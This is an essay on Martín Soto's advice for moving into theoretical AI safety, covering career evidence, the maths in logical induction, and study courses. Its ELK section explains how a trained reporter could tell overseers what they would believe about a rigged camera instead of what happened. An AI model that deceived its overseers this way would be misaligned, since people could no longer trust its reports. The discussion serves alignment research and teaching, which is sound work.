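# Martín Soto's advice on moving into theoretical AI safety

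## The post, its author and how the advice was gathered

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most technical researchers in the field run experiments on existing AI systems, but a smaller group uses mathematics and philosophical argument, often to study systems that nobody has built yet. "General advice for transitioning into Theoretical AI Safety" is a guide for people who want to join this smaller group. Martín Soto, a logic student in Barcelona, published it on 15 September 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field's informal writing appears, and on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. He had spoken privately with more than 20 AI safety researchers, and he condensed their advice into 13 points that nearly all of them endorsed and five on which they disagreed.

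Almost all current AI is built with machine learning. Instead of writing rules by hand, engineers let an algorithm adjust a very large set of numbers until the system performs well on many examples. Because nobody writes the system's goals down directly, it may end up pursuing something its makers did not want. *AI safety technical research*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the field as a search for technical solutions that prevent unwanted behaviour in AI systems. 80,000 Hours uses "alignment problem" for the narrower task of finding a technical way to prevent misalignment. Alignment research is work on that problem, and Soto uses the phrase almost interchangeably with AI safety research.

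### The question of July 2022

About two months before the guide appeared, Soto asked for advice himself in a LessWrong post, *Which one of these two academic routes should I take to end up in AI Safety?* He wrote that he had finished bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics, with moderately good grades and a fairly advanced thesis in mathematical logic, and had only recently learned about AI safety. He was choosing between a master's in pure and applied logic in Barcelona and a three-year PhD in mathematical logic in Vienna. The master's was almost entirely pure mathematics, and he expected excellent grades in it. He leaned towards the master's because it left room for a later PhD closer to AI, but he thought a PhD at his age might carry more status, and he was not certain that an AI-related PhD was the best way into the field.

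Thomas Kwa, another LessWrong user, replied that a list of two options was unlikely to contain the best thing Soto could be doing, and offered ten more instead of choosing between the two. Soto could look outside academia or outside Europe, do a PhD in computer science, or find an internship. He could take a gap year to learn the basics of one subfield of alignment, perhaps with some independent research, and then do a PhD somewhere like the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Kwa also suggested building up abilities besides mathematics, so that few people could match the combination. His other ideas were small steps for learning more before a large commitment: testing his skill at machine learning, taking an introductory AI safety course run from Cambridge to see which theoretical problems suited him, summarising some papers to try out technical writing,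 and finding out where his comparative advantage lay. Kwa also warned that research can do harm if it makes AI more capable faster than it makes AI safe, so any plan to enter the field needs an account of how it helps safety more.

This way of thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or working years. Kwa's essay *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* gives the example of Ana, an imaginary software engineer who earns $150,000 and spends a tenth of it on socks for her colleagues. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. By Kwa's figures, the same socks would then do 40 times as much good for a local homeless person on $5,000 a year, and 400 times as much for someone on $500. Ana could compare two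 colleagues carefully and still miss this much larger difference. Kwa suspected Soto of making the same kind of mistake with his two universities.

Soto thanked him and said that some of the routes were feasible for him at the time and others were not. According to his web page, Soto did eventually take the Barcelona master's. His question came from a doubt about whether a future theorist needs a degree connected with AI, which came up again in September as one of the five points on which the researchers who advised him disagreed.

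### What the post contains

Soto wrote for graduates and researchers in the abstract disciplines of mathematics, theoretical computer science and philosophy. He thought the existing guides mostly served programmers and machine-learning engineers, because most people in the field do applied research, which has many more open positions, and because applied careers are more standard and so easier to give advice about.

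Other guides support Soto's claim. The technical advice in *How to become an AI safety researcher* is largely about training and debugging models, choosing Python libraries and modifying standard algorithms, with a shorter passage for people who would rather do theory. Soto allowed one exception, a short post by Andrew Critch of CHAI, almost certainly *From math grad school to AI alignment*. In it, Critch advises mathematics PhD students to read the basic arguments about AI and existential risk, then read three to ten papers from CHAI's bibliography, and then write something technical. If the writing impresses one of the established research groups, he advises asking for a visit at that point. The advice is sound but very brief, and a philosopher would find little of use in it.

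Soto divides theoretical research into two kinds. One kind, mathematical research, uses decision theory, game theory, statistics or logic to work out how complex systems will behave, and its main purpose is to clear up confusion about basic concepts. Much of it is called agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and beliefs are, used to reason about AI systems that do not yet exist. His examples are Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of learning agents.

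In conceptual research, which is looser, people devise overall approaches to alignment and look for flaws in them, mostly by informal argument and forecasting. Soto's examples are Paul Christiano's ELK and Critch's ARCHES. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In the standard illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief could fool the cameras. The AI may well know that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train it to tell its owners even when the camera image looks fine. ARCHES is a long survey that sorts research directions by how they might affect humanity's survival.

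The *AI safety technical research career review*, also from 80,000 Hours, describes the field in much the same way, as a spectrum from experiments on current systems to conceptual and mathematical research. Soto also calls the division between applied and theoretical work gradual.

The advice itself comes under short headings. Six of the agreed points concern skills:

- read other researchers' agendas, meaning their stated programmes of problems, and learn why some of them failed;
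- acquire general research skills, which nearly always takes a mentor;
- build up a picture of the whole alignment problem, even a coarse one;
- pick up basic machine-learning theory along the way, and give mathematics more focused attention;
- do not assume that the deepest graduate mathematics is necessary;
- find a good intellectual environment.

Seven concern careers:

- talk to people in the field;
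- try to join a team or organisation with ties to effective altruism;
- apply everywhere;
- propose collaborations to researchers directly;
- apply for funding;
- publish notes, summaries and results early;
- keep a career plan in mind.

The five disputed points are these:

- how valuable academia is;
- whether one's studies need to be about alignment;
- whether to begin from a senior researcher's view of the problem or look at it with fresh eyes;
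- when to start independent research, outside any university or employer;
- what makes a person hireable, though here Soto thought the differences small.

In his 18 points, Soto names linear algebra as a typical prerequisite and mentions logic and decision theory in passing, but he does not list the mathematical subjects a newcomer should study or put them in order. He does not list programmes either, though he mentions CHAI as a place to do a PhD on alignment, points to 80,000 Hours for career coaching, and tells readers to watch the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, for openings.

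### What 20 conversations can show

Soto says little about his method. The conversations were private and informal, so he kept everyone anonymous by default and offered to name any researcher who asked. He published no list of questions and no counts, and he does not say how he chose the researchers, how many declined, or where they worked. He reports that "almost everyone" endorsed the 13 agreed points, which could mean, for example, that 18 out of 20 researchers agreed when asked directly, or only that researchers generally did not object. Soto was also new to the field, which probably helped him ask what newcomers want to know but left him less able to judge the answers.

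The number of conversations is a secondary problem. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, Guest, Bunce and Johnson analysed 60 interviews with a fairly homogeneous group and found that all the themes had appeared by the twelfth. A small sample is more likely to miss rarer opinions. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* gives the chance that a view held by a share *p* of a population comes up at least once in *n* random interviews as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 interviews, a view held by one researcher in ten has an 88% chance of appearing, and a view held by one in fifty has only a 33% chance. Soto therefore very likely heard the field's common opinions and its large disagreements, but may well have missed an unusual opinion that was correct.

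That calculation assumes a random sample, but his included only people who agreed to talk to a student they mostly did not know. One point they agreed on is that newcomers should contact researchers and ask for advice. The sample excludes people who ignore such messages, and they might have answered differently.

A deeper problem is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from people who came through a process while ignoring those who did not. Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy (2021), in *Beware survivorship bias in advice on science careers*, call it a major flaw in much scientific career advice. Rabaiotti got job opportunities through drinks with senior scientists, while Kennedy had to leave English literature because she could not afford to live on insecure, badly paid teaching. People who could afford to work unpaid tend to assume that the next generation can too. Soto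 allows for this when he recommends independent research to people whose finances are relaxed, but he does not raise the problem about the advice as a whole.

The logic is easy to state. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, point out that any feature common among successes may be just as common among failures. By Bayes' theorem,

P(success | feature) / P(success) = P(feature | success) / P(feature).

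Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of working theorists contacted senior researchers early on. If 90% of everyone who tried to enter the field did so too, the ratio is 1 and the habit doesn't predict success. If only 30% did, people with the habit succeeded at three times the average rate, though the habit might not be the cause, since confident and well-connected people write more emails. Conversations with insiders can help estimate P(feature | success) but not P(feature), which also depends on people who tried and left.

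*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from two training programmes, and others who were too scared to apply for any technical research job after one bad encounter with a top researcher at a conference. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and the number matters for advice such as "apply everywhere". Dan MacKinlay, in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025), modelled a career change as a gamble and asked how many people the field should want to take it. Encouraging a great many people makes sense if a few recruits are vastly more useful than the rest, even though most will fail. But if good candidates are all roughly alike, the wasted effort from each extra applicant soon outweighs what they add. Telling which is true would take data on success rates and on the spread of candidates'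 quality, and MacKinlay found neither available. He was mainly worried about mid-career professionals, and thinks the problem is probably milder for people starting out, as most of Soto's readers were.

*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven researchers, most of them named, and warns that they were not a random sample and that readers should keep survivorship bias in mind. That is more candid than Soto's post, and the names let readers see whose careers the advice is based on. But the warning may make little difference. Lifchits and colleagues showed people five very successful companies, whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, and had them acknowledge that the examples were one-sided. The participants then bet real money on whether a graduate's or a dropout's new company was more likely to succeed. Those who had seen dropouts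 were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout.

Seniority is not much of a guarantee of good advice either. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson had people play a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, but there was more of it, and readers believed it had helped them more. A short game is very different from a research career, so this is only a reason for some caution about eminent advisers.

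The post is still decent evidence of what people inside the field believed in 2022, and the answers to some questions depend mostly on those beliefs. Researchers decide whom to mentor and often whom to hire, so when they describe what impresses them, they are describing some of the criteria by which newcomers will be judged. But they are guessing from their own and their colleagues' careers when they say whether a mathematics PhD or a year of independent research produces better alignment work.

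Readers did little to check or correct the account. The post drew no comments on the EA Forum. An April 2025 copy of LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page, an index of posts about recruiting and supporting researchers, lists it with 12 points and no comments. A post on seven traps for new alignment researchers, published twelve days after Soto's, got much more attention, with 176 points and ten comments in the same index.

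## Whether to choose theoretical work at all

Before his 18 points, Soto considers whether newcomers should do theoretical work at all. He argues that theoretical methods give more general results, which might still hold if engineers build AI in some new way or when AI becomes far more capable, the case that mainly worries him. But he also warns that general solutions may not exist and that theorists get little feedback. An experimenter may find out in a week that an idea is wrong, while a theorist can build on a bad definition for years. Soto found no agreement among researchers about whether theory or applied work helps more. He concludes that the field needs people working on all approaches, and that newcomers should choose mainly by how well the work suits their abilities and tastes.

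That last step needs another premise. The good someone can expect to do in a line of work is roughly *v* × *f*, where *v* is what one more capable researcher adds there and *f* is how good this particular person would be at it. Theory is the better choice when

*v*(theory) × *f*(theory) > *v*(applied) × *f*(applied).

Fit settles the choice by itself only if the two values of *v* are about equal, and uncertainty about them does not make them equal. Suppose an applied researcher is certain to add 1 unit, while a theorist adds 10 units if the theory works out and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of success is one in two, the theorist's expected contribution is 5 units, and applied work is the better choice only for someone who would be more than five times better at it. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected contribution is 0.2 units and the advice reverses. In both cases, one could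 fairly say that nobody knows which kind of work will turn out to help more.

The field needs people on all fronts, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to choose theory, because a field can need both theorists and experimenters and still have too many of one. Most of the people Soto spoke to wanted a "non-trivial percentage" of researchers in theory, but he doesn't say whether the percentage in 2022 was too low.

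The argument can be repaired if people differ in fit much more than the two kinds of work differ in value. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, gives his opinion, without data, that for most pairs of safety jobs, the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one matters much more than any other difference in impact. Other defenders of mathematical work add that the people drawn to it are often better at mathematics than at machine learning. They concede that if these people were equally good at both, machine learning might be the better use of their skills.

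Soto also softens his rule. He tells readers to form their own view of whether theory can help before committing to it, and says that trying some theory early does not prevent anyone from moving to applied work. Read this way, the rule is much easier to defend, because personal fit decides only for people who have thought about the question and are still unsure.

### Testing your fit on a stolen diamond

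Soto's first test of fit uses *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. The test is to read the report, spend a good number of hours on the problem, and try to come up with strategies or find holes in other people's. The report is suitable because a reader can start on it with almost no background.

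Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to keep showing it. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor must in some sense have accounted for the rigging in order to predict it.

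A natural proposal is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Engineers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that it keeps answering truthfully in harder scenes.

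Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" expresses what the predictor has inferred in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that is inside the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

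| Scene | Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fails to get in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and rigs the camera perfectly | No | No | Yes |

People would mislabel the perfectly rigged scene, so it cannot go into the training data with a correct label. The two reporters give the same answers in every other scene, so they get the same score. If people mislabel a few of the simple scenes, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter, since it copies their mistakes. Nobody has shown that training would produce the human simulator, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible story in which a proposal fails is enough to reject it.

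ARC treats this as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who looks for a story in which it fails. The builder's next idea is to have a trusted person run the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an onlooker, and label the scenes truthfully. A reporter that simulates the onlooker now gets those scenes wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible from everything people understand. It catches every trick a person could think of, but misses one that depends on physics nobody knows. The builder can then use AI to teach people more, or have them adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker replies that the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

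After a few hours of this, a reader knows whether they have their own ideas about such a problem and whether they can find the flaws in those ideas before someone else does. They also know how it feels to have an afternoon's work refuted in a single sentence. Soto says only that people who enjoy the test would "probably not be miserable" in theoretical research, and that a good fit also takes aptitude and background.

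80,000 Hours suggests a longer trial of perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and as many again trying to come up with new ideas about it. It also suggests asking whether you could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if you had worked towards it as an undergraduate, which is a rougher and more demanding test. ARC, one of the few organisations hiring junior theorists in 2023, was open to people with no research background, but looked for creativity, experience with proofs, algorithms or formal definitions, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

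ELK can give faster feedback than much theoretical work, since counterexamples can come within minutes. Christiano and colleagues think they can move faster on simplified worst cases than by waiting for experiments. Somebody who likes that pace may still hate spending two years on a definition that no one can refute or use. A person with a gift for proofs may also wrongly rule out theoretical work because they find ELK hopelessly vague. For the more mathematical side, 80,000 Hours points to an assignment at the end of a lecture by Michael Cohen, then a graduate student at Oxford.

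Readers can also check their ideas against other people's. ARC held a contest for proposals and published the results in *ELK prize results*. One proposal that received an honourable mention considers two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers respond to what is actually happening. Readers could test this proposal against a reporter whose answers vary with some hidden fact unrelated to the diamond. ARC admitted that its judging involved many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards, so even this feedback is less clear than being shown a wrong answer in mathematics.

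### Experiments or foundations

Ngo thinks fit matters most, but he still steers most newcomers towards experiments. He writes that even the theoretically minded should work with neural networks regularly and learn to code. He has noticed that many junior researchers want to do "conceptual research", and he tells them to assume it is useless until it leads to code or a theorem, which they will have to produce themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, which means working out how AI could lead to catastrophe, though he finds most of that too vague as well. He expects junior researchers who plan to think mainly at a high level to drift away from useful work, whereas Soto assures newcomers that they lose little by spending some time on theory.

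Soto objects to beginners doing loose theory, but he has nothing against theory itself. He puts alignment theory among his three most promising research areas, though he is not optimistic about any particular line of it. He argues that even a partial success could matter a great deal because knowledge connects in unexpected ways, as when the beaks of finches turned out to bear on nearly all of biology. But he also thinks success depends on exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. In terms of the formula above, *v* may be high, but *f* is close to zero for most people.

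Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical theory of learning agents is one of Soto's examples, takes the opposite view. She told Will Petillo in an interview that nobody can safely extrapolate from experiments without a theory. A trend can hold for years and then break when systems enter a new regime, or companies can switch to algorithms that behave differently. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them before anyone builds them. Kosoy wants both kinds of work, but thinks that theory has fallen behind and that the next researchers should go there. Soto's argument lacks this claim about where additional researchers should work.

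Kosoy's own work gives some idea of what mathematical research is like, as opposed to a conceptual problem such as ELK. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that you will take just the second. It has to simulate you to predict this, so you cannot also simulate it without circularity. Kosoy built a theory of agents that have only a partial description of a world too complicated for them to simulate, and showed that it gives the best behaviour in puzzles of this kind. She sees several ways such a theory could make AI safer. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI, to show how real systems will behave. It could also lead to new kinds of AI that people understand from the start. Failing both, researchers could prove things about simple algorithms and reason by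 analogy to the messy ones.

All of this takes time, and Kosoy thought there was enough because she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered this kind of mathematics and helped to fund her, expected it much sooner and moved into public outreach and policy. Other defenders of foundational work answer that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that regulation might delay it by a decade or two, and that methods that work for roughly human-level AI may fail for much stronger AI. They also point out that many machine-learning projects in safety study problems that theorists had identified years before.

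Critics compare agent foundations to string theory, saying that its practitioners reason about idealised superintelligent systems without making predictions testable on current or near-future AI. One researcher in the field replied that he is instead looking for a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions. Another had predicted that language models would be good at approximating a theoretical ideal predictor, which considers every possible program and favours simple ones. He reported that they are, but called the evidence very loose. That evidence also concerns prediction, not a system's goals. So the critics are wrong that there is nothing to test, but they can fairly say that the field has given experimenters little to use so far.

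### Theorists and AI mathematicians

None of these people was writing for a world in which AI proves theorems better than mathematicians do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that a result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented.

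In a May 2026 LessWrong post, one writer argued that this is good news for safety. The writer expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could do AI research by itself, so proofs would become easy to produce before the most dangerous systems existed. If alignment is hard, the writer reasoned, guarantees are worth having, and they had just become much easier to get. A supporter added that developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, whereas a safety method may have to work every time. Others replied that a better theory of training could just as well make AI more capable.

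The more serious objection concerns which theorems to prove. One commenter thought there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. Another said that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs guarantees. OpenAI's release includes a theorem that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. ELK has no comparable formal statement. Before a model could prove that some training method produces an honest reporter, somebody would have to define "honest reporter" in a way that excludes the human simulator. ARC was still looking for the right question after the report came out. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it recast the problem as telling apart a model's different reasons for predicting that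 a diamond will appear on camera.

Proofs that are easy to get do help with definitions, because a theorist can quickly find out what a proposed definition implies and drop it if the result is absurd. But someone has to recognise the absurdity. DeepTech (2026) reported in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* that the code for the Riemann proof runs to some 17 million lines, and that a computer had checked it before people had made sense of it. Such a proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but it would do much less for agent foundations, where the main purpose is to clear up people's confusion. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, makes a similar point about OpenAI's papers in *The Mathocalypse*, arguing that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them, unless people are happy to hand the understanding over to AI as well.

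AI could also become superhuman at answering well-specified questions but remain poor at inventing useful concepts. The commenter who asked for better concepts raised this possibility, and the May argument's author thought it less likely but did not rule it out.

A human theorist's skill at proving things therefore seems to be losing value, while skill at posing problems and recognizing bad ones seems to be gaining it, at least for now. This inference assumes that models are still worse at finding good concepts than at finding proofs, and they could improve at concepts as suddenly as they did at proofs. If the inference holds, Soto's ELK test is still a good one, since finding the hole in a plausible proposal is close to the skill that remains scarce. A strong record in pure mathematics would be a weaker predictor of a newcomer's contribution than it was in 2022.

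The change also affects what mathematicians give up by leaving their field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, collected 268 answers from graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and they answered before the news of the Riemann proof. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Anyone who does feel this way gives up less by moving to AI safety than they would have before, but that doesn't make the work more valuable, and others will have the same idea.

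DeepTech reported that more than three-quarters of the respondents said the speed of AI was draining their motivation to do research. Soto counted enjoyment as part of fit, and someone who loves mathematics mainly for the proving could lose motivation in alignment theory for the same reason.

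## What to study, and how much mathematics is enough

Four of Soto's agreed points are relevant to what someone trying theoretical work should learn.

Soto thinks newcomers can probably pick up basic machine-learning theory as they go, while mathematical skill takes more focused attention. He writes that people without a mathematical background often struggle with prerequisites such as linear algebra, but mathematicians rarely have trouble understanding machine learning. He also thinks newcomers probably don't need the deepest parts of graduate mathematics. Studying the basics of a discipline helps at first, but further study soon helps less, and the time is then better spent applying those basics to alignment. Advanced study does train the mind, though there may be better ways to do that.

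His other two points are about alignment itself. He advises newcomers to read research agendas and work out why each one became popular or why it failed, which teaches them the field's vocabulary and which difficulties keep coming back. He also advises them to build a picture of the whole problem. Most of the researchers agreed that the field needs a complete strategy, and Soto expects it to come from people who have the whole problem in their heads. Even someone who prefers narrow, self-contained problems needs a rough picture of the whole to choose good ones.

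### The mathematics in logical induction

Soto supports his claim about graduate mathematics with one example from the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which relied heavily on mathematical logic. Scott Garrabrant worked there without a doctorate in logic, and Soto says Garrabrant used fairly standard concepts, closer to the level of a recent graduate than of a recent PhD. Readers can check the level of the mathematics in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016).

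The paper is about uncertainty over logical facts. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin that nobody has looked at, but not for a digit of π that nobody has computed. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then that statement follows logically from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but no real mathematician is that sure before calculating it.

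Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible winnings grow without limit. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n*. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could get rich by selling. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted quickly.

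It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders react to them. Take a sentence that means "my own price is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, and if it is 60 cents the sentence is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues get around this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For a single sentence with price *p*, let *T*(*p*) be the number of shares a trader wants to buy, with a negative number for selling. Then consider the function

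*f*(*p*) = max(0, min(1, *p* + *T*(*p*))),

which raises the price when the trader wants to buy, lowers it when the trader wants to sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. Since *f* is continuous, some price satisfies *f*(*p*) = *p*. At that price the trader either does nothing, buys at a full dollar, or sells for nothing, and cannot profit in any of these cases. With one sentence, this follows from the intermediate value theorem, which students meet in a first calculus course. With many sentences it takes Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which gives the same result for a cube of any finite dimension. The final algorithm combines the efficient traders, each on a budget, into one large trader and sets each day's prices against it.

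| Mathematics | Its use in the paper |
|---|---|
| Propositional and first-order logic | The sentences that traders bet on |
| Representability of computable functions | Turning claims about computer programs into sentences of arithmetic |
| Gödel's diagonal lemma | Building sentences about their own price |
| Polynomial-time computation | Defining an efficient trader |
| Limits and continuity | Describing prices in the long run, and excluding traders who react in jumps |
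| Brouwer's fixed point theorem | Finding prices at which a trader can't profit |
| Probability theory | Testing whether the prices behave like sensible beliefs |

Soto is right about the level, since a good mathematics student could meet nearly all of this before starting a doctorate. The paper's treatment of first-order theories comes from a standard logic textbook. Garrabrant has suggested that people who want to do this kind of work learn enough mathematics to understand all the fixed point theorems, which is demanding but limited.

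Knowing the ingredients is far from enough to write the paper, though. It runs to well over 100 pages with its proofs and, more importantly, Garrabrant and colleagues had to find the right definition. They list 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from this kind of reasoner, some dating back to the 1950s and 1960s. They designed their algorithm to have just two: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more turned out to follow. They also knew that no algorithm could have all 17, because one of the remaining five conflicts with properties that theirs has. Given the definition, an AI system of late 2026 could probably write many of the proofs. But finding the definition took judgement and a good knowledge of earlier failures, which supports Soto's advice to read failed agendas.

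Garrabrant's own training also weakens the example. He has a PhD from UCLA, in combinatorics rather than logic, according to his profile page, *User:Scott Garrabrant*. His case shows that a trained mathematician can learn enough logic for a new problem, but it gives no reason to think that someone with only a first degree could have done the same. This fits Soto's separate point that newcomers need research skills and usually get them from a PhD, even an unrelated one, though a reader who remembers only the example could easily miss it. MIRI also had specialists in logic, such as Sam Eisenstat, who had done research in mathematical logic at the University of Waterloo and whom MIRI hired from Google (MIRI 2017).

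### What the courses teach

Study guides and courses are better evidence than one career, since the people who write them have to say what they expect of many different people. The older guides mostly agree with Soto. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares tells readers to learn the basics, such as probability theory, and then study one topic that interests them in depth. One of the recommended books was a hard textbook on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which mathematical structures make a set of axioms true. In the LessWrong discussion *MIRI Research Guide*, a MIRI researcher admitted that readers needed only about the first two chapters for the institute's work on "tiling agents", which are agents that build successors they can trust. An introductory logic book would be an easier way to learn that material. Someone in the same discussion warned that readers of a well-known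 book on homotopy type theory, a modern foundation for mathematics, tended to get drawn into studying homotopy for its own sake.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, recommends breadth over depth in his *Study Guide*. He borrows models and mathematics from many fields to understand real agents, so he wants newcomers to know a little of each. He also observes that researchers give very different advice about entering the field, usually based on the path they took themselves, and says his guide does the same. A reader pointed out that Wentworth tells people to skip prerequisites but recommends linear algebra, probability and calculus, which are the prerequisites for most of the rest.

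A 2025 course gives a clearer idea of the minimum mathematics needed for Kosoy's kind of theory. In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin offered six weeks of learning theory at four hours a week. Gergely has a mathematics PhD from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. They required no degree, but wanted applicants to have the "mathematical dexterity (not domain knowledge)" of a university mathematics major, and tested for it with one fairly easy question and one hard one. A reader with only school mathematics asked what to read and was recommended three books, on set theory, probability and the theory of computation.

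One of their topics, PAC learning, shows what dexterity without domain knowledge means. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of possible rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits *m* random examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any such bad rule survives is then at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*), where |*H*| is the number of rules. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

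*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million rules, an error of at most 5% and a 1% risk of failure, 369 examples are enough. The argument uses only elementary probability and logarithms, but a student who takes an hour to follow each line will not keep up with a course made of such arguments.

The six weeks were also only a beginning. Gergely had written questions leading towards Kosoy's research, and he and Kōshin realised that teaching everything needed to answer them would take a long course. A mathematics graduate is therefore ready to start on this agenda, but has a lot of specialised theory to learn before contributing to it. Soto's warning about diminishing returns is least useful here, because the advanced mathematics is part of the research.

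The most detailed recent curriculum is the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in London run by Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes the course as having "more math and less coding" than a well-known course for research engineers. The April 2026 version had 20 modules, one for each day of teaching.

| Cluster | Days | Main contents |
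|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | What the problem is, how companies train their models, and how the field approaches it |
| Learning | 5 | Why deep learning works, how networks change during training, and which training examples cause which behaviour |
| Interpretability | 4 | Machine-learning engineering, the inner workings of networks, and whether different minds form the same concepts |
| Agency | 5 | Reinforcement learning, ideal agents, agent foundations, learning what people want, and models of the world |
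| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | AI systems that debate each other, hidden messages and backdoors, and proofs about networks |

The day on agent foundations is enough to introduce its ideas, but learning to use them takes longer. It covers much of MIRI's old programme, including logical induction, tiling agents and decision theory, as well as Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI designing a successor with the same axioms, since it cannot prove that the successor's proofs are reliable.

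Iliad lists linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, some theoretical computer science and deep learning as prerequisites. A student who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether that was enough. An organiser replied that it would probably have got them into the April group, but could not say how the standard would change. Being admitted to the course wouldn't mean that the student was ready for research. Still, the example supports Soto's advice, because the organisers select mainly for mathematics and are willing to teach the practical side of machine learning in a day, in two groups according to experience.

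But the same curriculum suggests that "basic machine-learning theory" covers more than it did in 2022. Deep learning is among the prerequisites, and the learning and interpretability clusters take up nine of the 20 days. The balance is similar in the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto that began in September 2026 and lists Iliad's curriculum as suggested reading. It has no formal prerequisites, and only one of its ten weeks of lectures is about agency and decision theory. Someone who wants to work on decision theory or logical uncertainty can still learn machine learning on the side. But much of the other mathematics in these courses is about trained networks, and a newcomer to it should study the networks as seriously as the mathematics.

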